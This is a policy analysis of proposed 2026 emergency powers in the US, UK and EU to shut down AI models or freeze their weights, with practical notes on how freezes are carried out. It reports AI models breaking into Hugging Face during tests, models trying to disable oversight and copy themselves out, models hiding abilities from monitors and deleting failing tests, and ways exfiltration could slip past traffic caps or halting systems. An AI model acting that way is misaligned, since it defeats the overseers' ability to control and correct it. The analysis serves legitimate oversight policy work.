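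The power also depends on whether other people are willing to obey. In April 2022 Commerce issued a denial order against Aeroflot, the Russian airline, for flying aircraft covered by American export rules into Russia without licences. Aeroflot kept using the planes within Russia while Commerce repeatedly renewed the order. The order could still hurt Aeroflot, because an airline needs spare parts and maintenance, and suppliers who provided them risked penalties. Someone who had already copied a model to a foreign server would need chips and electricity to run it, but nothing more from the developer.

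## The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that one was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. Hugging Face had reported the breach a week earlier. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

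Two days after the disclosure, House members introduced two bills that would let the government stop a dangerous model in an emergency. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four colleagues sponsored the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a much longer bill whose emergency powers are in section 8.

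The break-in helped draw attention to both bills, but work on them had started earlier. Lieu's published draft is dated 13 July, and the FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The earlier start may explain why the Kill Switch Act fits the incident less well than its sponsors suggested.

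Neither bill has become law. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the act's sponsors, was pushing in August for a September committee vote and for new language on containing models. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action after the bill went to two House committees on 23 July. At least eleven other AI bills were further along in the House, but none of the eleven that Saxena (2026) counted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* had reached the floor by mid-September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the delay to a lack of consensus and to President Trump's opposition to regulation. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that a few senators were still trying to act before the November elections.

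As of early December, neither bill appears to have left committee or gained a Senate counterpart. Both will expire when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) notes that members of the new Congress want stricter AI rules but that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto.

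### What counts as an incident

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the technical means to shut down their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. It would apply to AI systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing, valued at market rental prices. A company would be covered if it runs such a system, offers it to others through an online service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. The Secretary would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

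A start-up that had trained a very capable model but sold nothing would be exempt unless the Secretary changed the definitions. It is less clear whether the bill covers unreleased models, because the $500 million must come from "such technology", which could mean the particular model or all of the company's qualifying models. If it means the particular model, the bill would not cover the unreleased model that helped break into Hugging Face.

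The Secretary can issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. This can be sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down a model, or a model hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system. It can also be conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. The remaining kind is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples of this include a model that changes its own safety restrictions and one that gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

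The Secretary might not have to wait for a disaster, because only one of the four kinds requires any harm. The loss-of-control definition is also very loose. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is arguably pursuing a goal that nobody intended.

But none of this counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws. The exclusion makes sense because developers might test less if a bad result could get their model shut down. But it also rules out some of the best early evidence of danger. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which supports the bill, cited controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves onto outside servers. Those tests could not support an order under the bill.

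The Hugging Face break-in also began in a test. The government could argue that a model attacking another company's live systems is no longer in a controlled environment. OpenAI could answer that the test was still running and that the bill also exempts "other structured testing", which it does not define. The government probably has the better argument, but the bill's sponsors could easily have avoided the dispute.

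The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to both this incident and the June order against Anthropic, for which Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law". It is doubtful that the bill addresses the June case, because the worry then was a jailbreak, and a model that complies with a request it should have refused is not obviously out of control.

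### Orders from Homeland Security

After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The bill lists stopping the model from answering, cutting off its users, suspending particular accounts and shutting the model down. When writing the rules on shutdown capability, the Secretary must also consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

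All of these steps restrict the use of a model, but none stops anyone from moving its weights. However, the order "may include" the listed actions, which suggests the Secretary could add others. If a model had just tried to copy itself to an outside server, a ban on making new copies would seem proportionate.

The bill does not require the Secretary to warn the company or hear from it before issuing the order, or to give it written reasons. The Secretary must, however, send Congress a report that includes the determination behind the order. The order has no expiry date.

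A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of how the system has been running). It must also notify users and operators as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. The department then verifies compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. Without the preservation requirement, a company might delete the model that caused the incident before investigators could examine it. But a company that shut its model down and sent the weights to a data centre in Singapore would still have preserved them.

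The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied, so the company has a decision within a week. It also has 60 days from the order to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill doesn't require the company to ask for reconsideration first or stop the court from suspending the order, so the company could probably ask for a suspension on the first day. But the court has no deadline, and it might have little to review if the Secretary had acted overnight and given no reasons.

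Disobeying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other breaches up to $2 million a day. The Secretary can impose either penalty only after giving the company notice and a chance for a hearing. A daily penalty works better for enforcing a shutdown than for preventing copying. The smallest company covered by the bill earns about $1.4 million a day from its models, so it would lose money by continuing to serve them at a penalty of $20 million a day. But copying is over within a day, and a company might accept a $20 million penalty to get a valuable model out of the country.

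The Attorney General could ask a judge to stop a violation that is about to occur, which would be more useful. But the government would first need an order that forbids the transfer.

### Imminent catastrophic risk

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce. The power covers any "frontier developer", meaning an organisation that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These orders have no minimum revenue requirement, so they would cover the start-up that escapes the Kill Switch Act.

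The Secretary may suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the company's share price does not count as damage. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

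The bill sets a low threshold for how soon a disaster might happen, though the disaster must be large. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a risk can be present long before any harm is close. If a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, the risk arguably exists from the day people can use the model, even if no one has started planning an attack. The definition doesn't require a court to hold the Secretary to the ordinary meaning of "imminent", though a court might do so.

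The bill also excludes risks from information the public can already get from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. A developer therefore could not use this exclusion merely by showing that a rival's model gives the same answers, which was one of Anthropic's main arguments in June.

Because section 8 covers development and internal use, it applies to models that have not been released to the public. The Secretary could respond to an incident like the one at Hugging Face by restricting the tests, for example allowing them only on machines with no internet connection. The bill expressly lets an order depend on whether the developer has particular safeguards or security measures.

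Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents to Commerce, including loss of control and unauthorised access to weights. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, puts the deadline at 72 hours and notes that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm, though the government can still act only on large events. The biggest developers must also hire a licensed outside auditor. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that an auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. Both deadlines would give someone copying weights plenty of time to finish.

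### Provisional orders and their clock

The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The Secretary must normally first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard. The Secretary can skip this if the risk is so imminent that it "forecloses" notice, but must then serve written reasons with the order and promptly give the developer a chance to fix the problem. Congress must receive the order and those reasons within three days.

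The bill does not mention the other ground that Lord Hoffmann accepted in *Olint*, the risk that a warning would help the developer defeat the order. Suppose Commerce has a week to act but believes a phone call would prompt the developer to move its weights that afternoon. The Secretary could argue that the call itself would make the risk imminent, but it would be safer for the bill to cover this case directly.

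After receiving a provisional order, the developer has ten days to apply for a hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the application. The provisional order lapses seven days after the decision or 45 days after service, whichever comes first, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order. A final order lasts up to 90 days. The table counts days from service and assumes the Secretary takes the maximum time.

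| Developer's application | Decision due | Provisional order lapses | Final order issued that day lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Day 31 | Day 38 | Day 128 |
| Day 10 | Day 40 | Day 45 | Day 135 |
| None | None | Day 45 | Day 135 |

Applying immediately therefore saves the developer a week at most. A developer that does not apply risks a final order from the Secretary as soon as the ten days are over. If the Secretary misses the deadline for a decision, the provisional order continues until day 45, but the Secretary cannot issue a final order before making the decision or after the provisional order has lapsed.

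The hearing gives the developer some protection. Commerce must hand over all the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. Anthropic had no such hearing in June. But the Secretary who issued the order can choose the hearing officer.

A final order requires a written finding that states the facts and the main reasons behind it. If Commerce has published methods for assessing this kind of risk, it must apply them to the model and attach the results. The Secretary can renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but must make a new finding based on current facts for each renewal. This requirement is stricter than the one for renewals in the DEBT Box case. Commerce can't repeat a provisional order against the same conduct unless the facts have materially changed.

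The developer can apply at any time to have an order lifted, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer. The order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them.

### When a judge can look at the order

Section 8's main weakness is that no court can review or suspend a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. In the first case in the table, the developer might have to wait until day 38 to sue. The suit would go to the federal trial court in Washington, which would have another ten days to set a schedule and no fixed deadline for a ruling. A trade-secret seizure, by contrast, needs a judge's approval from the start.

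If the Secretary never issues a final order, the developer may never get to challenge the provisional order on its merits. Commerce could restrict a model for six weeks, obtain concessions from the developer and let the order lapse. The restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days, well under six weeks.

The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's "structure or authority" under the Act, is unconstitutional. A developer could therefore go to court at once to argue that a six-week restriction without a judge denies due process. It could not use the exception to argue that Commerce had misread a test result. The wording leaves unclear whether the exception covers a claim that Commerce had applied a valid law unconstitutionally, perhaps to punish a company for its political views.

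The judge can set aside a final order if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. Under this test, which is the usual one for federal agency decisions, the judge considers whether the Secretary had a reasonable basis for the order and cannot set it aside just because he or she would have assessed the danger differently. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

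The government can get to court much faster. If someone has violated an emergency order or is about to, the Attorney General can ask for an injunction, and the judge must grant it without the usual proof of irreparable harm. If the order is provisional, the judge might have to enforce the restriction without considering whether Commerce had good grounds for it. This is presumably meant to save time, but a judge who can quickly hear an application to enforce an order could also spend an hour reviewing the evidence behind it.

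Violating an order under the FRONTIER Act carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million, half the maximum in the Kill Switch Act, and each further day counts as a new violation. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act also has criminal penalties. Anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The threat of prison might stop an engineer from sending the files even if a fine on the company would not.

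Neither bill provides compensation for a developer that loses business because of a mistaken order.

### A transfer to a foreign data centre

Suppose officials learn that an American developer will send the weights of a powerful model to a foreign data centre the next day. They have evidence that the model could help people build cyber weapons, and they think the data centre is badly protected.

The Kill Switch Act would probably not help, because the developer has chosen to move its own files and the model has done nothing that would count as a covered incident. The bill covers a model that gains unauthorised access to its own weights, but not an executive who emails them to someone. If the same model had hidden an ability from its monitors the week before, Homeland Security could issue an order about that incident and try to include a ban on transfers. The developer would reply that the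 ban was unrelated to the incident. The department would have a better argument if moving the weights abroad would make the model harder to shut down.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary's power to block a transfer of weights depends on who receives them. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The Secretary could forbid selling the weights to a foreign buyer or publishing them for anyone to download, because both are deployment. But the definition excludes giving a model to a third party mainly so that the third party can develop or evaluate it. To block a transfer to a foreign testing company, Commerce would have to argue that the transfer was part of the model's development, a term the bill does not define.

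If the data centre belongs to the developer's own foreign subsidiary, there may be no third party. A rented data centre adds one, but the landlord receives the files only to store them and has no right to run or modify the model. The bill does not define "internal use" either. Running the model abroad for the company's own staff would surely qualify, but it is less clear that moving the files counts as use, and storing a backup there looks even less like it.

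The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so the drafters evidently thought about storage. But the power to issue orders covers only development, deployment and internal use. Commerce could therefore find that keeping weights in a badly protected building creates a catastrophic risk and still have no clear power to forbid it. A judge might well conclude that Congress left storage out of that power on purpose.

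The Secretary of Commerce could try to get around this by forbidding all internal use of the model unless every copy stays in named American data centres, since an order can depend on security measures. Most developers would obey, because they need their models every day. But a developer prepared to stop using the model for a few weeks could send the weights abroad anyway, and would break the order only when someone bound by it started using the model again. It would be simpler to add "storage or transfer" to the list of things the Secretary may restrict.

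Under the exclusivity clause, Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately. The sponsors seem to want to prevent another order like the one in June. The clause might not succeed, because it applies only if catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason for a restriction. Commerce could cite the danger of foreign military use, as it did against Anthropic, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

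If sending weights to a subsidiary is not development, deployment or internal use, the clause does not apply, and Commerce keeps whatever export powers it has. A developer could exploit the uncertainty by arguing that the transfer was mere storage if Commerce used section 8, and that it was deployment, which only section 8 could stop, if Commerce used an export-control letter.

### Thieves and file hosts

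An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act binds the developer, its affiliates and their successors. It also binds anyone else who has "actual notice" of the order and acts together with them in the restricted activity. A cloud company that knew about an order against publishing a model and helped the developer publish it anyway would itself be violating the order. Commerce should therefore serve the order on the cloud company and the developer at the same time. But a company that only stores the files may not be taking part in development, deployment or use, so the gap over storage affects file hosts as well.

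Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security can give orders only to a company that meets the revenue test. A large cloud company that sells access to someone else's model might itself meet the test. A site that only hosts files for download probably would not, because it does not run the model.

A thief who takes weights from a developer is acting against the developer, and an order addressed to the developer would not bind the thief. The FRONTIER Act extends an order to altered versions of the model, such as compressed or fine-tuned copies, and to later models trained largely on the model's outputs or weights. This stops a developer from evading an order by making a small change and renaming the model, but it does not bind anyone else.

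Commerce might be able to issue a separate order against a thief who set up a company and fine-tuned the stolen model. Under the bill, the computing used in the original training counts towards a modified model's total, so the thief's company could qualify as a frontier developer. This reasoning would not cover a thief who ran the model unchanged, because that thief would not have trained anything. Neither bill authorises officials to seize the files, so the government would need a criminal warrant, or the developer would have to go to court over its trade secrets.

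## Emergency powers over AI in Britain and the European Union

Alex Sobel, a British MP from the governing Labour Party, proposed an emergency shutdown power several weeks before the two American bills appeared. In a speech on 2 June 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), he told the House of Commons that there was "no big red button" to shut down a dangerous data centre.

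Sobel wanted to add one to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates Britain's 2018 rules on the computer systems behind essential services and extends them to data centres. He wrote his amendment with ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter controls on AI, and 11 MPs from several parties supported it.

### What Sobel's amendment would have allowed

The amendment, published as UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026), would have let ministers create the power through regulations, so the power would not have existed on the day the bill became law. Under those regulations, the Secretary of State could have ordered the shutdown of a whole data centre or of an AI system running in one. No judge would have had to approve the order.

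The Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to a compromise of the security or operation of an important computer system, and that the compromise was reasonably likely to lead to a catastrophe. This would have applied whether or not the AI system was acting autonomously. Catastrophes would have included large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security and severe, large-scale harm to human life.

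Sobel told MPs that the power he proposed would also cover the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres, and that ministers could act on good evidence that something was about to go wrong. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported a similar claim by ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti. The text does not really support these claims. It requires that a compromise already exists and that the AI system is available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services, so it would not cover a model still in training, with no users. Superintelligent AI appears only in a list of subjects that ministers would have to cover in a report every six months.

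The amendment does not promise operators any advance notice, although Computer Weekly also reported that they would get as much as possible. The Secretary of State would have to give written notice of action already taken, with reasons, as soon as reasonably practicable, and tell the operator that it can go to the High Court. The court could then confirm, change or cancel the requirements, or order compensation, which neither American bill offers.

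But the notice and the High Court application apply to a separate power from the shutdown order. The amendment would have made it an offence for a data centre to ignore its duties to prepare for a shutdown. Under the separate power, officials could have closed the premises or switched off systems themselves if they believed that someone had committed this offence or was about to. An operator that obeyed a shutdown order would have had to rely on judicial review, the usual way to challenge a minister's decision, which rarely leads to compensation. Parliament would have received a report on any shutdown order within seven days.

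The duties to prepare were probably the most practical part of the proposal. Data centres would have had to install the equipment needed to carry out an order, keep a secure line to the Secretary of State and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they could not have reopened until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another.

A data-centre shutdown would protect weights better than an order to stop serving a model, because a server with no power can't send files, but it would also cut off every other customer in the building. A shutdown would not have been available against a developer that was only planning to move its weights, since nobody would have compromised anything.

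### Why the government refused

The Commons passed the bill on 16 June without Sobel's amendment. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords and called it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the idea in September. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere, according to BBC reporting relayed by Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

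This is a reasonable objection to a national shutdown of a model that runs mostly on American servers, although a shutdown could still stop an attack launched from a British data centre. The objection is weaker against a freeze on weights, because if thieves are copying a model from a server near London, stopping them matters even if the developer has other copies in Virginia. The thieves do not have those copies.

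Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national-security risks. In October, ministers added their own AI provisions to the cyber bill. The government's stated aim was to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

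Smith's critical commentary *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) described a much broader power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models and punish those that refuse. She objected that Parliament had almost no time to examine it, and that Britain depends on American and Chinese models whose developers might delay releases there. Inspections could give officials evidence for an emergency order but would not stop a transfer.

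### Directions under the British bill

The bill already contained a power that might do so. Part 4 lets the Secretary of State give directions to regulated companies for national security reasons. Clause 43, as introduced, covered cases in which an actual or threatened compromise of a company's computer systems endangers national security. When the government published the bill, it gave isolating a high-risk system as an example of what a direction could require, and isolating a server from the internet is very close to freezing the files on it.

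Suppose hackers have broken into servers that a developer rents from a cloud company in Britain and are copying the developer's model weights. A minister could direct the cloud company to disconnect the servers, because the bill regulates such companies, the hackers have compromised the company's systems, and the theft of a powerful model could plausibly threaten national security. If the developer rents only space and electricity in a data centre, the operator can't tell weights from any other file, but it can still cut the connection.

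Clause 43 fits badly if the developer itself decides to send the weights abroad, because a company that copies its own files has not compromised its own systems. It is also unclear whether the developer would be a regulated company. Baroness Kidron proposed an amendment in the Lords to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service included generative AI models. The government changed the clause during the summer. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that ministers wanted the bill's summary of Part 4 to refer to "particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests", and proposed a separate clause on "vendor-related directions". The broader wording might help a minister who wanted to stop a voluntary transfer, but the summary itself confers no power.

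Parliament could also find it hard to check a direction. During the committee stage, Ben Spencer, a Conservative, asked whether someone in Parliament could scrutinise directions that ministers had redacted for security reasons, and the minister said yes. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026) records that Spencer raised the matter again two weeks later, after receiving a letter from the government.

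None of this is law yet. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to the bill on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 allows officials to take a model off the market. It gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, sole responsibility for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Developers have had to follow these rules since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act.

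Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The office can do so to check whether a developer is following the rules, if the developer's documents do not show this, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can request access through the interface that customers use or by other technical means, and can ask for source code. It must give the legal basis, purpose and reasons for its request and set a deadline, so the developer learns that officials are worried about its model.

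Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with the developer's basic duties, such as documentation;
- steps to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about one;
- restricting the supply of the model, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it.

The word "request" is misleading, because a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't expressly require an evaluation before a recall, but without one the Commission would find it hard to show that the recall was necessary.

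The developer's rights come from Article 94, which applies Article 18 of a product safety law, Regulation 2019/1020. Officials must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the developer how to challenge it. Before acting, they must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond. If health, safety or another public interest protected by the relevant law makes the matter too urgent for that, they can act first, but they must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

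So the Commission can act without a hearing in an emergency. Like the one in the FRONTIER Act, this exception covers urgency but does not mention the risk that a warning would help the company defeat the measure.

### No interim measures

The AI Act does not give the Commission a separate power to order interim measures against general-purpose models, although the Commission has such powers in two related fields. In competition cases, it can impose temporary measures if an initial review of the evidence suggests a violation and there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, gives it a similar power when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to users. National authorities can take provisional measures under the AI Act, but only against AI systems (the products built on models) and normally only after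 giving the company time to correct the problem.

The urgency exception only partly makes up for this, because it lets the Commission skip the hearing but does not lower the standard for the measure itself. An interim power would let officials act on preliminary evidence, as a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would.

Even where the Commission has such a power, it has rarely acted quickly. In June 2019 it told the American chipmaker Broadcom that it planned to impose interim measures over exclusive deals with customers. It imposed them almost four months later, in October, using the power for the first time in 18 years. Threatening to use such a power can work faster. On 22 April 2024 the Commission announced that it intended to suspend a scheme in the TikTok Lite app that rewarded people for watching videos, and gave the company two days to respond. TikTok suspended the scheme on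 the second day. The threat was credible because TikTok had a large European business to protect. TikTok also couldn't get around a suspension by copying the scheme to Singapore, as a developer could with model weights.

The Commission does not appear to have restricted or recalled a model under Article 93 so far. In November 2025 it proposed changes to the AI Act, mainly to delay the rules on high-risk systems, but it proposed none to Articles 92 to 94.

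### Could anyone stop a copy tonight?

Suppose an American developer keeps a copy of a powerful model on a rented server. On a Saturday evening in early December 2026, officials learn that the developer will send the weights to a badly protected data centre outside Europe before morning.

If the server is in Frankfurt, the Commission would struggle to use Article 93. Its powers to restrict or withdraw a model concern supply on the EU market, and sending files out of the EU does not supply anyone there. A recall is meant to take a model back from people who already have it. A more promising option is to ask the developer to keep the weights where they are as a measure to reduce systemic risk, because the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to protect them against theft, and its preamble mentions securing the weights. But the Commission would first need an evaluation that had raised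 serious concern, and it could not complete one overnight. If the developer had never released the model in Europe, the Act might not apply, since it excludes research and development before a model reaches the market.

The 27 European commissioners would normally have to approve a request collectively, although they can authorise one commissioner to take certain decisions for them. The request would go to the developer, because Article 93 of the AI Act does not let the Commission give orders to data centres.

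German export officials might have a more useful power. The EU's rules on goods and technology with both civil and military uses treat sending software abroad electronically as an export. A national authority can tell an exporter that it needs a licence, even for an item on no control list, if the item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. This power resembles the American "is informed" letter and has the same weakness. Officials need evidence about what the recipient will do with the model, and evidence that the recipient has poor security is probably not enough.

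If the server is in London, the new bill has no force until it becomes law, and even then clause 43 would be a doubtful basis for stopping a voluntary transfer. The most promising existing tool is the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets a minister review deals that give someone control over sensitive assets, including software and trade secrets. The minister can issue an interim order to pause a deal during the review. In 2022 the government used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, so it can apply to intangible assets.

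A single minister could therefore act immediately, without a judge's approval, to stop the developer from selling the weights to a foreign buyer. The minister probably could not stop the developer from storing a backup in a foreign data centre, because the data centre's owner would gain no right to use the model. To block the backup, officials would have to use export controls similar to the EU's, or persuade a High Court judge to grant an injunction even though the government had no ordinary legal claim to the files.

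## Carrying out a freeze on model weights

After a judge or minister signs the order, someone has to find every copy of the weights and reach the people who can block access to them before anyone makes another copy. Engineers at the developer and its cloud providers do most of this work, and they can do it much faster if they have prepared.

### Locking the files

Engineers can identify each copy by its cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. Identical files give the same string, and changing a single weight gives a different one. At one gigabyte a second, hashing a one-terabyte model takes about 17 minutes. An inspector can later rerun the function to confirm that the listed files are still there and unaltered, without copying them.

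The hashes can't show that the list is complete. A search by hash also misses any copy that someone has compressed, encrypted or fine-tuned. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a compressed version of a Mistral model, which would not have matched the original's hash. RAND researchers advised developers that year to keep all copies of their weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. This would make it harder to steal the weights or to leave a copy off the list.

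A developer can also encrypt the stored weights and keep the decryption key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses the key without revealing it. The order can then forbid the module's operator from unlocking the weights for any new machine. Encrypted copies that have already left the developer's systems are useless without the key. If the developer might disobey, a third party can hold part of the key. But encryption does not protect the unencrypted weights that servers ordinarily keep in memory to answer users' questions, or any unencrypted copy saved before the order arrived.

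Limiting outgoing traffic helps because weights are so large. A one-terabyte model that takes 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits a second takes more than nine days at 10 megabits a second. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced such limits and a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. A machine answering users sends only text, so it can work under a fairly low cap. But a thief who controls a thousand such machines could send a different part of the model from each, so the developer has to watch the total traffic as well.

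OpenAI went further and moved its most advanced training into offline environments, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026). Its strongest models still found unexpected paths to the internet when the company had them attack the new barriers. A finished model also has to leave the offline environment before customers can use it.

### Why stopping the model is not enough

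In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks every job running a model on the company's research machines. The system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, which makes it a fast way to carry out a shutdown order. It is also designed to stop the output if the system itself fails.

The system, like any shutdown, would leave the stored weights open to copying, because they could be copied with an ordinary file-transfer program, which produces no model output to halt. The system would help more if the model itself were trying to escape, since a model acts by producing output, such as a command to copy its own files. But if the model had already started a separate transfer program, that program could keep running after the model stopped, so the engineers would also have to end the transfer and block the connection.

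The 35 seconds also start only when someone decides to act. TechSpot reported that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and must pause the activity if staff can't rule out a breach within another 30 minutes. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, an hour could pass before anyone stopped the job, which is enough time to make four full copies of the one-terabyte model at 10 gigabits a second.

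### An employee's cloud account

Suppose a developer's security team discovers that an engineer has copied a model to a personal cloud account. Before it has an order, the developer can revoke the engineer's access, hash its own copy of the file and save the network logs, which may identify the account. It can also ask the cloud company to suspend the account, though the company may not want to lock out a customer based only on an employer's claim. The developer should not contact the engineer yet. xAI alleges that Xuechen Li changed his password on the day it emailed him to demand its files back.

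When a judge grants an order without notice, the developer's lawyers should serve the cloud company first, and the engineer only after the company confirms that it has locked the account. The company has to block the password, disable any keys that let programs log in, sign out any devices that are still logged in, and disable any links that let anyone download the file. It also has to stop any automatic copying to other accounts. It should suspend the account rather than close it, because closing an account can delete everything in it.

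The company can then preserve the file where it is and give the developer the access logs. If nobody has downloaded the file, the order has probably worked. Once served, the engineer must hand over the passwords and devices and list any other copies.

The order comes too late if a copy has already left the account. Consumer storage services often copy files automatically to every linked computer, so the engineer's home laptop may have had the model since one o'clock. A court can still order the laptop seized, or the police can get a warrant. A download to an address that nobody recognises is much worse, because the developer must first find out who has the copy.

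### A planned release or a move abroad

An agency might learn at six in the evening that a developer will publish its model weights at nine the next morning. Developers often upload a model to a private page on a hosting site in advance, then make the page public on schedule. If this developer has done so, one click would publish the weights, and a call from the agency might prompt someone to click early.

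The agency should therefore serve the hosting site, the company that stores the developer's files and the developer itself at the same time. By seven, the host can lock the page so nobody can make it public. The storage company can block access to the weights from every machine except the ones serving customers. The developer has to cancel the release and switch off any backup program that would send the files elsewhere. It could reasonably have until midnight to list its copies and their hashes, and an independent engineer could start checking the list in the morning.

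If the developer is moving the weights abroad, the storage company is the most important recipient of the order, because it can refuse to copy the files to its data centres in other countries. But the developer may already keep copies abroad, as backups or to give local users faster answers. The agency should ask about these early, because blocking another copy may achieve little if the destination country already has several.

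An order that arrives during the transfer can still work, because developers usually split a large model into many files and a recipient who is missing a tenth of them generally can't run it properly. The order is too late once the recipient has every file and any key needed to decrypt them. If the weights are being published, that could be less than an hour after the download page opens.

The agency has fewer options if the developer owns its data centre and stores the files itself. It could order the internet provider to cut the connection, but this would take all the developer's services offline and would not stop someone from carrying the files out on a drive. If the agency can't trust the developer's staff to obey, it needs officials at the building.

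### A copy on an unknown server

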